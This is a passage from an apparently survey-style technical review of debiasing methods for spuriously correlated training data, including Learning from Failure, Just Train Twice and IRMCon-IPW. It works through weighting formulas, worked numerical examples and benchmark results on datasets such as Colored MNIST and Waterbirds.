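CE_B is the bias model's loss on the example, and CE_D is the main classifier's (D stands for "debiased"). Suppose the main classifier gives the true digit a probability of 0.4 on both an aligned and a conflicting image, for a loss of 0.92 on each. If the bias model gives the aligned image's digit a probability of 0.98, its loss is 0.02, so W = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.92), or about 0.022. If the bias model gives the conflicting image's digit a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.61, so W = 4.61/(4.61 + 0.92), or about 0.83, which is about 39 times the aligned image's weight.

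As the main classifier gets better at an example, CE_D falls and W rises towards one. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the falling loss offsets the rising weight. Their product, CE_B · CE_D / (CE_B + CE_D), is always smaller than CE_B. An aligned image on which the bias model's loss is near zero therefore adds almost nothing to the weighted loss, however badly the main classifier does on it.

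The ratio becomes unstable once both networks fit an example. If the bias model gives the true label 0.999 and the main classifier gives it 0.9999, the losses are 0.0010 and 0.0001, and W is 0.91. If the main classifier's probability falls to 0.99 at the next update, W drops to 0.09, although both networks are still nearly certain of the right label. When both losses reach zero, W is undefined. Each such image has only a tiny gradient, but with 199 of them for every conflicting image, the effects of their erratic weights can add up.

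Nam and colleagues therefore computed W from a moving average of each loss, in which the newest value counts for 30%. In the example, W would then drop to 0.24 instead of 0.09. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) write in *Signal Is Harder to Learn Than Bias* that LfF also divides each loss by the largest loss in its class before computing W. They object that both the averaging and the division distort the weights.

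### Results against methods with bias labels

Nam and colleagues compared LfF with Group DRO and REPAIR, two methods that were given the true colour or corruption of every training image. REPAIR chooses weights so that the classifier's internal representation carries as little information as possible about the spurious attribute. All figures are accuracies on unbiased tests, averaged over three runs.

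| Training data | Aligned | Ordinary | LfF | REPAIR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 82.51% | 84.50% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 56.40% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 48.74% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 26.26% | 29.26% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 95% | 41.27% | 58.57% | 54.05% | 57.92% |
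| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 99.5% | 17.37% | 34.11% | 31.03% | 34.25% |

LfF surprisingly matches or beats methods that have more information. One likely reason is that the labels can divide the data into very small groups. When 99.5% of Colored MNIST is aligned, the 300 conflicting images are spread over 90 combinations of digit and colour, so Group DRO has to estimate each rare group's loss from about three images, whereas LfF pools all 300. On the CelebA portraits, which have only four groups, Group DRO predicted hair colour slightly better, with 85.43% against 84.24% for LfF and 70.25% for ordinary training.

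These averages hide a loss of accuracy on aligned images. Nam and colleagues report accuracy on conflicting images separately, and a tenth of the unbiased test images are aligned, so we can calculate the accuracy on aligned images from the two figures. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned training images, LfF raised accuracy on conflicting images from 28% to 63%, while accuracy on aligned images fell from about 100% to about 62%. The main classifier almost stopped using colour, as intended, but on data where the training colours still matched the digits, it would give over a third fewer correct answers than the standard classifier.

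Nam and colleagues also kept the bias model but replaced the weights with RUBi, a rule that masks the main classifier's predictions during training according to the bias model's output. When 99% of the images were aligned, accuracy was 52.41% with RUBi and 74.01% with the weights. This gap is much larger than weighting's advantage over the product of experts on HANS, though RUBi is a different rule from the product.

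LfF loses its advantage over ordinary training when conflicting examples are more common. Vandenhirtz and colleagues re-ran it on newly generated versions of Colored MNIST without tuning any settings. With 0.5% conflicting images, LfF reached 60.42% accuracy, compared with 43.70% for ordinary training. With 5%, ordinary training led by 85.48% to 81.18%, the reverse of Nam and colleagues' result, and with 20% it led by 94.92% to 70.18%. LfF's accuracy fell by about 12 points between 10% and 20% conflicting images, even though the data had become less biased. Fazla and Hashemi's condition may explain this, because it requires a larger head start for the spurious feature to be learned first as α falls. If the bias model learns some of the digit task, W no longer picks out the conflicting images. Mucsányi and colleagues note that the method also fails when colour is the task, because the bias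 model then learns the feature that the main classifier needs.

### How W differs from an inverse probability

If the bias model gives the true label probability b_y, its loss CE_B is the logarithm of 1/b_y. The inverse probability weight would be 1/b_y if b_y were an accurate estimate of p(y | b). But LfF is not designed to estimate p(y | b) accurately. It uses generalised cross-entropy to make the bias model overconfident, and W depends on how that model's loss compares with another network's.

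On Colored MNIST, LfF's weights can differ greatly from the stabilised weights p(y)/p(y | b). With 99.5% aligned images and ten equally common digits, p(y | b) is 0.995 for an aligned image and 0.005/9, or 0.00056, for a conflicting one. The stabilised weights are therefore 0.1 and 180, a ratio of about 1,800. They make all ten colours equally common for each digit by giving the 300 conflicting images 90% of the total weight, which reduces the effective sample size to about 370. With the values of W computed above, the ratio is 39 and the conflicting images get 16% of the weight. Colour would still predict the digit for 84% of the weighted data. LfF therefore reduces the correlation without balancing the data, and avoids giving nearly all the weight to 300 images.

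W also changes as the main classifier trains. If the classifier's probability for the true digit rises from 0.4 to 0.9 on both images, W becomes 0.16 for the aligned image and 0.98 for the conflicting one. The ratio of the second weight to the first falls from 39 to 6, although colour and digit are as strongly correlated as before. W is therefore best read as ranking examples by how much harder they are for the bias model than for the main classifier.

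Such a ranking mixes the influence of the setting with other kinds of difficulty. Suppose an image of a 3 has the usual colour for a 3 but is labelled as a 7. Both networks will get it wrong, perhaps with a loss of 5 each, and W will be 0.5, which is 23 times the weight of a typical aligned image. The bias model's loss makes this worse, since Zhang and Sabuncu designed it to leave mislabelled examples unfitted. A correctly labelled image that is hard for both networks is also up-weighted. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, some corruptions are probably harder to recognise than others, which would raise W for whole classes even though p(y | b) is the same for all of them by design. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) raises the same concern that the signals from bias models in general may reflect ordinary task difficulty or noise.

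Fazla and Hashemi see the opposite problem, that the spurious feature dominates the loss, so a loss-based score cannot separate easy birds from difficult ones on the same background. They score the difficulty of the background with a bias model trained mainly on its own low-loss examples, and the difficulty of the bird with a second network trained with the product of experts. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on a tenth of the images, chosen with both scores, gave a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than ordinary training on all of them.

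### Changes to the weight and to the bias model

Researchers still build on LfF and use it as a baseline. *EMO-Debias* (2025) adapted it to recognising emotions in speech, and *BiasEdit* (2026) compares it with newer methods. Most attempts to improve it change either how the weight depends on the bias model or what the bias model learns.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues removed the main classifier's loss from the weight, leaving

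w = (1 − b_y)^q

with q = 0.7. At q = 1 this is Clark and colleagues' weight. There is no ratio of two small numbers, so it needs no moving average. They tested both weights in the same system, which also learns to reconstruct its input images. With 0.5% conflicting images, the new weight raised accuracy from 64.17% to 71.63% on Colored MNIST and from 24.59% to 27.30% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, and results usually varied less between runs. The reconstruction part seems to have a price, since plain LfF reached 30.04% on the same Corrupted CIFAR-10 data.

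Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, train the bias model first, again with generalised cross-entropy. They then sample each example with probability proportional to the size of its gradient in the bias model's last layer. This is closer to the previous weight than it looks. The size of that gradient is the length of the example's feature vector multiplied by a factor between 1 − b_y and 1.41 times 1 − b_y. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, accuracy was 96.88%, compared with 91.35% for LfF. (Both figures are far above Nam and colleagues' because Ahn and colleagues used a convolutional network, with which even ordinary training reached 60.94%.)

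The difference was much larger on a dataset with seven spurious attributes, each of which agreed with the digit in 90% of the images. Only 48% of the images agreed on all seven, so there was no clear division into aligned and conflicting examples. LfF scored 19.18%, ordinary training 25.23%, and Ahn and colleagues' method 61.38%. Part of their method's advantage came from random rotations and colour changes during training, since it scored 45.70% without them.

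Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, kept W unchanged and altered the bias model's training data. They found that even a few conflicting examples teach the bias model something about the task. In one experiment, they trained it with ordinary cross-entropy on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, and the main classifier reached 58.48% accuracy. When they removed four fifths of the conflicting images from the bias model's training set, the main classifier's accuracy rose to 81.58%. When they removed four fifths of the aligned images as well, accuracy fell to 63.21%, so the bias model also needs plenty of aligned examples.

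That experiment required knowing which images were conflicting. To identify them without such labels, Lee and colleagues first train five networks briefly with generalised cross-entropy, each from a different random start. They drop an image from the bias model's training set if at least three of the five give its label a probability below 0.99. The main classifier still trains on all the images. Using several networks helps because each may pick up a different part of the spurious attribute. In portraits where gender is the spurious attribute, one network relied on the lips and another on the hairstyle.

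With 1% conflicting images, this filter raised LfF's accuracy from 76.81% to 81.17% on Colored MNIST, from 69.24% to 75.08% on portraits labelled by age, and from 71.72% to 81.52% on cats and dogs whose colour correlates with species. Lee and colleagues report the best accuracy each run reached on the unbiased test set, so someone without such a set would probably do somewhat worse. The filter was less accurate on real photographs. It removed nearly 99% of the conflicting images from Colored MNIST, about 76% from the portraits and only about half from a set of action photographs. There, LfF alone had done no better than ordinary training, and the filter raised its accuracy by 3.2 points.

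## Just Train Twice: treating a first model's errors as the exceptions

Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, with a special loss for one of them and example weights that change at every step. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) replaces these with two rounds of ordinary training. Its method, JTT, stops training the first classifier early and treats the training examples it still misclassifies as the bias-conflicting ones.

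### The procedure and its results

JTT begins by training a classifier in the ordinary way for T passes through the data and then running it on its own training set. The examples it misclassifies form the error set E. A second classifier then trains on a new dataset in which each example from E appears λ times and every other example once. It therefore minimises

λ · Σ_(i in E) loss_i + Σ_(i not in E) loss_i

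Each weight is either 1 or λ and stays the same throughout the second round. With λ = 1, JTT is ordinary training. T must not be too large, because a network that trains for long enough fits every example and leaves E empty. Liu and colleagues chose T and λ for each dataset using validation data with group labels. They settled on T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 for MultiNLI and CivilComments.

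The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last column shows how much of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO is closed by JTT. Group DRO uses the group label of every training example.

| Dataset | Ordinary | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
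| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

JTT also had higher worst-group accuracy than Learning from Failure on all four datasets. On Waterbirds, for example, Learning from Failure reached 78.0%. However, JTT lowered average accuracy relative to standard training, with drops ranging from 1.5 points on CivilComments to 7.6 points on CelebA.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check which examples JTT selected. Precision here is the share of the error set that comes from the worst group, and recall is the share of the worst group that ends up in the error set.

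| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The rest of the error set can still be useful despite the low precision, since other groups also need more weight. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group is in the Waterbirds error set, which is enough to estimate its makeup. It has about 257 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. JTT therefore finds about half of the 240 conflicting images, and more than half of the error set is aligned.

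When Liu and colleagues removed the aligned waterbirds from the error set, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80.7%. They suggest that waterbirds benefit from extra weight because they make up only 23% of the training data. The extra weight may also help by keeping the background from predicting the label. Based on the reconstructed counts, with λ = 100, waterbirds have 56% of the weight among land backgrounds and 68% among water backgrounds, so the background is a weak predictor of the bird type. Without the extra weight on the 136 aligned waterbirds, waterbirds would have only 13% of the weight among water backgrounds, and a water background would predict a landbird.

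Liu and colleagues also tried up-weighting exactly the conflicting images, using the true labels to find them. Worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's. On Waterbirds, up-weighting the conflicting images by a factor of about 19 would make label and background independent, but waterbirds would still have only 23% of the total weight. JTT's mistakes in picking out the exceptions therefore also happen to correct the imbalance between the classes.

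Which images from a group are in the error set matters little. Replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by just 0.7 points. Such uneven weights again reduce statistical precision, giving an effective sample size of about 355, less than a third of that with the stabilised weights.

On CivilComments, JTT mostly balanced the classes. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever demographic group they mentioned. Non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common. Liu and colleagues note that simple class balancing does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset. The 95% in the first table is therefore poor evidence that JTT can find exceptions to a shortcut.

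Keeping the error set fixed was important. When Liu and colleagues replaced it every 10 passes with the second classifier's current errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they replaced it every 50 passes. They saw a similar pattern with CVaR DRO, an older method that at each step trains only on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, and at some points in training its high-loss fraction included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. This may be because conflicting examples lose their extra weight as soon as the classifier gets them right, which lets the shortcut return, but Liu and colleagues leave the question open.

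### Do networks learn the shortcut first?

JTT works only if the first classifier at some point has learned the shortcut but not yet the task. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested this in *Complexity Matters* with artificial data, where they could set the difficulty of both the shortcut and the task. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The stable feature is a function of some positions, and it gives the label. The spurious attribute is a simpler function of other positions, and it agrees with the label in a chosen share α of the examples. The remaining positions are noise.

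They used two kinds of function. A parity function multiplies d of the numbers together. Changing any one of them reverses the answer, so a network gets no credit for knowing only some of them, and the difficulty grows exponentially with d. A staircase function takes the sign of

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d

Here each term helps the network find the next one, so learning is gradual. Qiu and colleagues consider this closer to what happens with real data.

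When the shortcut was a parity of 4 numbers, the stable feature was a parity of 10, and α was 0.9, the network at first relied entirely on the shortcut, so its errors were the conflicting examples, as JTT assumes. When the features were staircases of 7 and 14 terms, the network learned both at the same time and never relied entirely on the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues also calculated how much a shortcut delays learning of the stable feature. Once part of the network predicts as well as the shortcut allows, the gradient towards the stable feature is 4α(1 − α) times what it would be without the correlation. With α = 0.9, the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on aligned examples and 0.1 on conflicting ones. The remaining error averages 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a network that gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so the gradient falls to 36% of its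 value without the correlation. With α = 0.99 it falls to 4%. Given unlimited fresh data, however, the network eventually learned the stable feature even with α = 0.99.

Qiu and colleagues then tried to find the conflicting examples in two harder datasets. One had 60,000 strings with staircases of 10 and 14 terms and α = 0.9. The other had pairs of small photographs, one above the other, with cat or dog as the label, truck or car as the spurious attribute, and α = 0.95. They stopped the first network after every pass through the data and applied JTT's rule, as well as SPARE, which clusters a network's early outputs. The Jaccard overlap between the inferred and true minorities (the number of examples in both divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5 throughout. Up-weighting the best minority they inferred gave a worst-group accuracy of 42% on the strings and 53% on the photographs,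 where guessing would give 50%.

Ordinary training did leave room for improvement on the photographs. A network trained that way on the correlated pairs reached about 69% accuracy averaged over the groups, compared with about 85% for a network trained on pairs without the correlation.

An overlap below 0.5 does not by itself make JTT fail. JTT's error set on Waterbirds, as reconstructed above, has an overlap of only about 0.31 with the conflicting images, yet up-weighting it raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. Up-weighting also corrected the class imbalance there, though, whereas the labels in Qiu and colleagues' data were equally common to begin with. The poor accuracy they found after up-weighting is therefore more informative than the low overlap.

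### A proof for one simple shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a network learns the shortcut first in one small case. Each input has d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two differ (the XOR function), so neither is informative alone. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a small share of examples. The network has one hidden layer and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), updating on a new batch of examples at each step.

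The theorem describes the network after about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. With high probability, its accuracy is then close to 100% on aligned examples and close to 0% on conflicting ones, and it approaches these limits as d grows. Early in training, the shortcut and the XOR feature both grow exponentially, but the shortcut starts with an advantage of about √d. Once the shortcut is strong enough to classify the aligned examples confidently, those examples produce very little gradient, and the XOR feature almost stops growing.

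The proof requires small initial weights, a small learning rate and batches much larger than d. Its most restrictive condition is that the share of conflicting examples must shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d. If the share stays constant, only the early part of the proof still holds. LaBonte and Muthukumar also simulated training beyond that early part, with d = 100. When conflicting examples were common enough, several hidden units learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

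For an idealised network with a single hidden unit, they calculated how fast the XOR feature grows once the shortcut has settled:

rate = 2α(1 − α) log(α / (1 − α))

This is 0.40 with α = 0.9 and 0.09 with α = 0.99. When exceptions are ten times rarer, the network takes about four times as long to learn the task, so JTT has more time to collect the network's errors while it still relies on the shortcut.

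LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that T must be at least as long as the early phase, because errors made before it ends may have little to do with the minority. T also has a maximum if the network later learns the task. This fits Liu and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, where final accuracy was high with T between 40 and 60 and dropped on either side.

The theorem covers a shortcut that is clearly simpler than the task, but JTT failed in Qiu and colleagues' experiments because of shortcuts nearly as complex as the task. The theorem also assumes random initial weights, whereas most image benchmarks start from a pretrained network. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks can represent the stable feature well from the start and depend less on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, a network with random initial weights never learned to recognise the birds.

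### Signals from a fully trained network

Several later methods avoid choosing T by looking for the exceptions after training. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVaLS, which uses the loss on held-out data that the network has not memorised. It selects the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples in each class, then retrains only the network's last layer on them. The high-loss examples should come mostly from the minority and the low-loss ones mostly from the majority.

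Whether such a selection can balance the groups depends on how their scores are distributed. Ghaznavi and colleagues assume that, within a class, the network's scores follow one bell curve for the minority and another for the majority. If the minority's scores vary more, some pair of cut-offs always gives equal numbers from both groups. Otherwise the minority's share ε of the class must satisfy

ε ≥ sigmoid( −(μ_maj − μ_min)² / (2(σ_maj² − σ_min²)) − log(σ_maj / σ_min) )

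where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the two curves. Take standard deviations of 1.5 for the majority and 1 for the minority. If the means are 3 apart, a minority of 1.8% is large enough. If they are 2 apart, it has to be 12%. The method therefore needs a network that treats the two groups very differently, which is to say a strongly biased one. In practice EVaLS also takes the same number of examples from both ends, so it may miss the cut-offs that would balance the groups.

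EVaLS reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. It used no group labels for these results, because k was chosen by accuracy on environments inferred from the network's own predictions. The Waterbirds figure is weak evidence for the sampling rule, because the last layer trains on validation images, and in the standard Waterbirds validation set each type of bird already appears equally often on both backgrounds. CelebA is a better test because blond men are rare in its validation set too. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, the inferred environments hardly differed in their mix of groups, so Ghaznavi and colleagues used true group labels to choose k.

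Not having group labels can even help when there are two shortcuts. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset of paired images with two shortcuts, one labelled and the other, colour, unlabelled. Retraining the last layer on data balanced for the labelled shortcut left the network dependent on colour. EVaLS did better, especially when it chose k without group labels.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look at how examples cluster in the trained network's internal representation. They compute the centre of each class and assign an example to the minority if it lies closer to another class's centre than to its own. A waterbird on land, for instance, may lie closer to the average landbird. In a simplified model with two classes, where the spurious feature is B times as strong as the stable one, they prove that this rule separates the groups perfectly if

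(2α − 1) B² > 1

With α = 0.95, B only has to exceed 1.05, but with α = 0.6 it has to exceed 2.24. The condition closely resembles Fazla and Hashemi's for loss-based detection. Clustering removes the need to stop training at the right time, but it still depends on the shortcut being the stronger feature. Li and colleagues say that their method may not suit weaker biases.

On Waterbirds, sampling equally from the two inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.9%, about the same as JTT. Li and colleagues also rescale the representation so that each class gathers around the midpoint of its two groups, which removes much of the spurious feature. Combining this with equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4%.

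A third signal is how easily a small change to the image alters the prediction. Kumar blurs every training image slightly and flags those for which the fully trained network's prediction changes. He argues that the network classifies aligned images by a common rule that still works after blurring, but memorises the conflicting images one by one, so a small change can alter its predictions on them. The blur changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 conflicting ones, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. JTT's error set has a lower recall, about 49%, but a higher precision, about 46%.

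Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images, sampled the four resulting sets equally and trained again. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points on waterbirds on land but by only 3.2 on landbirds on water, from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% using the true groups. Landbirds on water may have gained less because, judging by the flag rates, about two thirds of the flagged landbirds were ordinary landbirds on land. In the resampled data, the background would still predict about 78% of the labels.

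These results come from one dataset and one training run, with a single blur size and no comparison against other detection methods under the same conditions. Waterbirds may suit this test unusually well because blurring removes fine detail and leaves broad areas of colour, so it affects the bird more than the background. A network that had learned to recognise plumage might also change its answer when the image is blurred. If the shortcut were a fine detail, such as a small mark on an X-ray, the blur might flag the aligned images instead.

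### Mislabelled examples look like exceptions

Wrong labels are a problem for all these signals, as they are for Learning from Failure. If a landbird on land is labelled "waterbird", it will have a high loss and lie closer to the centre of the landbird class. A fully trained network can fit it only by memorising it, so blur would probably flag it too.

Even a small amount of label noise can cause trouble because true exceptions are so rare. Suppose 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random. About 350 landbirds on land would then be labeled "waterbird", while only about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land would keep their label. A perfect detector of apparent exceptions would up-weight about seven false waterbirds on land for every real one.

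In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead set the weights by similarity to trusted examples. Their method, POTER, starts with a reference set of validation images whose labels and groups are known to be correct, drawn mainly from the minority groups. It then uses optimal transport to match the training data to this set, minimizing the total squared distance between matched images in a pretrained network's representation. Only images with the same label can match, so a landbird on water is not paired with a waterbird just because both have water behind them.

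The solution gives each training image a number f_i, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. Its weight is

w_i = exp(−f_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(−f_j / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. An ordinary waterbird on water is far from the reference waterbirds on land, so it gets a low weight. A landbird with the label "waterbird" is far from them as well, because it is the wrong bird, and it also gets a low weight. On the original Waterbirds data, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 6.32 for landbirds on water, compared with 1.87 for waterbirds on water and 0.31 for landbirds on land.

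Jo and colleagues flipped a share of the Waterbirds training labels and compared the methods' worst-group accuracy. AFR, the method most similar to JTT in this test, retrains the last layer, giving more weight to high-loss examples. KNN-RAD first corrects labels that disagree with those of similar images.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
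| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Even with the group labels it needs, Group DRO loses almost 18 points at 10% noise because it also raises the weight of whatever has a high loss. When Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups, KNN-RAD fell from 88.1% at 10% noise to 7.5% at 60%, presumably because most of the similar images then had wrong labels too. At 60% noise, POTER still reached 78.3%.

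JTT can still work when some labels are wrong. In a two-class version of Colored MNIST with 25% label noise, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 3.4% for ordinary training and 72.5% for POTER. In the usual construction of that dataset, the colour follows the noisy label. Wrong labels are then as common among aligned images as among conflicting ones, so up-weighting the first model's errors does not increase the share of wrong labels. Noise does the most damage when it makes aligned examples look like exceptions, as when someone mislabels an ordinary photograph.

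POTER resists noise partly because it uses better information. JTT uses group-labelled validation data only to choose its settings, whereas POTER computes every weight from such data and needs the labels to be correct. If a minority group has no validation examples, POTER has nothing to match that group's images against, and Jo and colleagues leave that case unresolved.

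## Estimating the context itself: inverse probability weights without context labels

Most of the methods above set weights from a classifier's errors or losses, so a mislabelled photograph can pass for an exception. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2022) object to all such weights in *Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa*, because an error alone does not show whether the setting is unusual or the classifier has not yet learned the class. A badly written 4 in the usual colour for 4s can have the same loss as a neat 4 in a rare colour, but only the second should gain weight.

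Qi and colleagues instead learn the context directly. By context they mean any property that does not decide the class, including both the spurious attribute and harmless variation such as the slant of a digit. Most work on stable features assumes that class is invariant to context, so a cat is a cat on grass or on a sofa. Qi and colleagues use the converse, that context is invariant to class, so grass looks like grass whatever animal stands on it. This lets them learn context from class labels, which every training set for classification already has, whereas finding features that are stable across contexts requires context labels. In their method, IRMCon-IPW, they treat each class as an environment and look for features that behave alike in all of them.

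### Features that tell members of a class apart

In the first step, a network φ learns to turn each image into a short vector (12 numbers for Colored MNIST). Each image x_i gets an altered copy x̃_i, for example flipped or with a little noise, and the network has to pick out that copy from among images of the same class. For class e, the loss is

L_e(θ) = Σ_(i in e) −log [ exp(θ φ(x_i)·φ(x̃_i)) / Σ_(j in e) exp(θ φ(x_i)·φ(x_j)) ]

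The dot product measures how similar two vectors are, and θ is a scaling factor fixed at 1. Losses of this type are called contrastive. Every image in the class of 4s has the shape of a 4, so encoding that shape does not help the network find the right copy, but encoding colour, slant or stroke width does.

Some features distinguish one 4 from another but mean nothing for other digits, such as whether the top of the 4 is open or closed. To discourage these, Qi and colleagues add a penalty adapted from invariant risk minimisation, a method that normally takes different contexts as its environments:

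Σ_e (1/|e|) [ L_e + λ |∂L_e/∂θ| ]

The derivative shows whether scaling all of class e's similarities up or down would lower the loss on that class. For a single image, it equals the average similarity to the images of its class, weighted toward the most similar ones, minus the similarity to its own copy. If a feature told 4s apart well but 7s hardly at all, the two classes would need different scales, so the penalty could not be zero for both.

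*Supplementary Materials for “Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa”*, by Qi, Tang and colleagues, proves that this works by showing that φ reaches the optimum only if it encodes context alone. The proof assumes that all classes share the same contexts, and it also treats context features as looking the same in every class. The second condition is hardly true of biased data, in which nearly all the 4s are blue.

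Strong bias also causes a practical problem. When 99.9% of the images are aligned, a batch needs about 1,000 images of a digit to include one in another colour, and colour cannot distinguish images that all share it. Qi and colleagues therefore use the bias model from Learning from Failure (LfF) to choose the batches, so that rare colours appear more often. Their method still depends on error-based weights, but only for a rough first balancing.

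A classifier trained to predict the digit from the context features showed what φ had learned. When 99.5% of the training images were aligned, its accuracy was about 99.5% on the training data, which is what colour alone allows, and about 10%, or chance, on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digit. The bias model in LfF did not follow this pattern, which suggests that it had learned something about the digits' shapes. The context features also formed clusters such as thin red digits and thick blue ones, so φ had also learned stroke width, although nobody had specified it.

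### The weight is still a ratio of losses

In the second step, φ stays fixed and a small bias classifier learns to predict the label from the context features, using the same generalised cross-entropy as LfF. The main classifier trains on the images, each weighted by LfF's relative difficulty score W, which is the bias classifier's share of the two classifiers' combined loss. This step differs from LfF only in the bias classifier's input. Qi and colleagues present W as an inverse probability, but W would not equal an inverse probability even if the bias classifier were perfectly accurate.

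On Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned images, the inverse probability weight of a conflicting image is about 1,800 times that of an aligned one. If the bias classifier gives the true digit exactly the right probability given the colour, and the main classifier gives it 0.4 on every image, W is 0.0054 for aligned images and 0.89 for conflicting ones, a ratio of only about 164. The aligned images would then keep 55% of the total weight, whereas making colour independent of digit requires 10%.

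In practice, the weights were closer to balance than this, probably because generalised cross-entropy makes the bias classifier overconfident, which further shrinks the aligned images' weights. Among images of the digit 4, the most heavily weighted colour had 28.9% of the weight with LfF and 11.3% with IRMCon-IPW. The near-balance is an improvement, but it depends on how overconfident the bias classifier becomes.

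Too much overconfidence can also reduce weights to zero. After five passes through the data in one LfF run, Qi and colleagues found that 33,400 of the 60,000 images had a weight of exactly zero, so the main classifier was learning nothing from them. To prevent this, they added a small constant to the weight formula. The constant also helped LfF, but IRMCon-IPW still performed better at every value they tried.

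### Results on digits, actions and drawing styles

The table gives average accuracy over three runs, on test images without the training correlation.

| Training data | Aligned | Ordinary | LfF | IRMCon-IPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 92.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 42.9% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.9% | 20.4% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.7% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
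| BAR | 95% | 65.2% | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| BAR | 99% | 52.9% | 48.1% | 55.3% |
| PACS, trained from scratch | – | 54.3% | 51.8% | 55.7% |

On Colored MNIST, the advantage over LfF is largest where exceptions are rarest. The invariance penalty explains only part of this advantage. With 99.5% aligned images, accuracy without the penalty was 79.3%, still above LfF, and the 1.7 points the penalty added are within the spread between runs. The penalty made a clearer difference with 99.9% aligned images, where accuracy without it was 60.1%. The rest of the advantage presumably comes from the contrastive features, the rebalanced batches and the added constant.

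BAR (Biased Action Recognition) contains photographs of six actions, each with a usual setting, such as climbing on a rock wall or throwing on a playing field. In the 99% version, only 17 of the 1,958 training images show an action in an unusual setting, or about three per action. On this version, LfF did almost five points worse than ordinary training, while IRMCon-IPW did 2.4 points better. Image augmentation had a far larger effect than either method. The ordinary classifier in the table was trained on strongly altered versions of the photographs, including random crops, and without these its accuracy was 35.2%.

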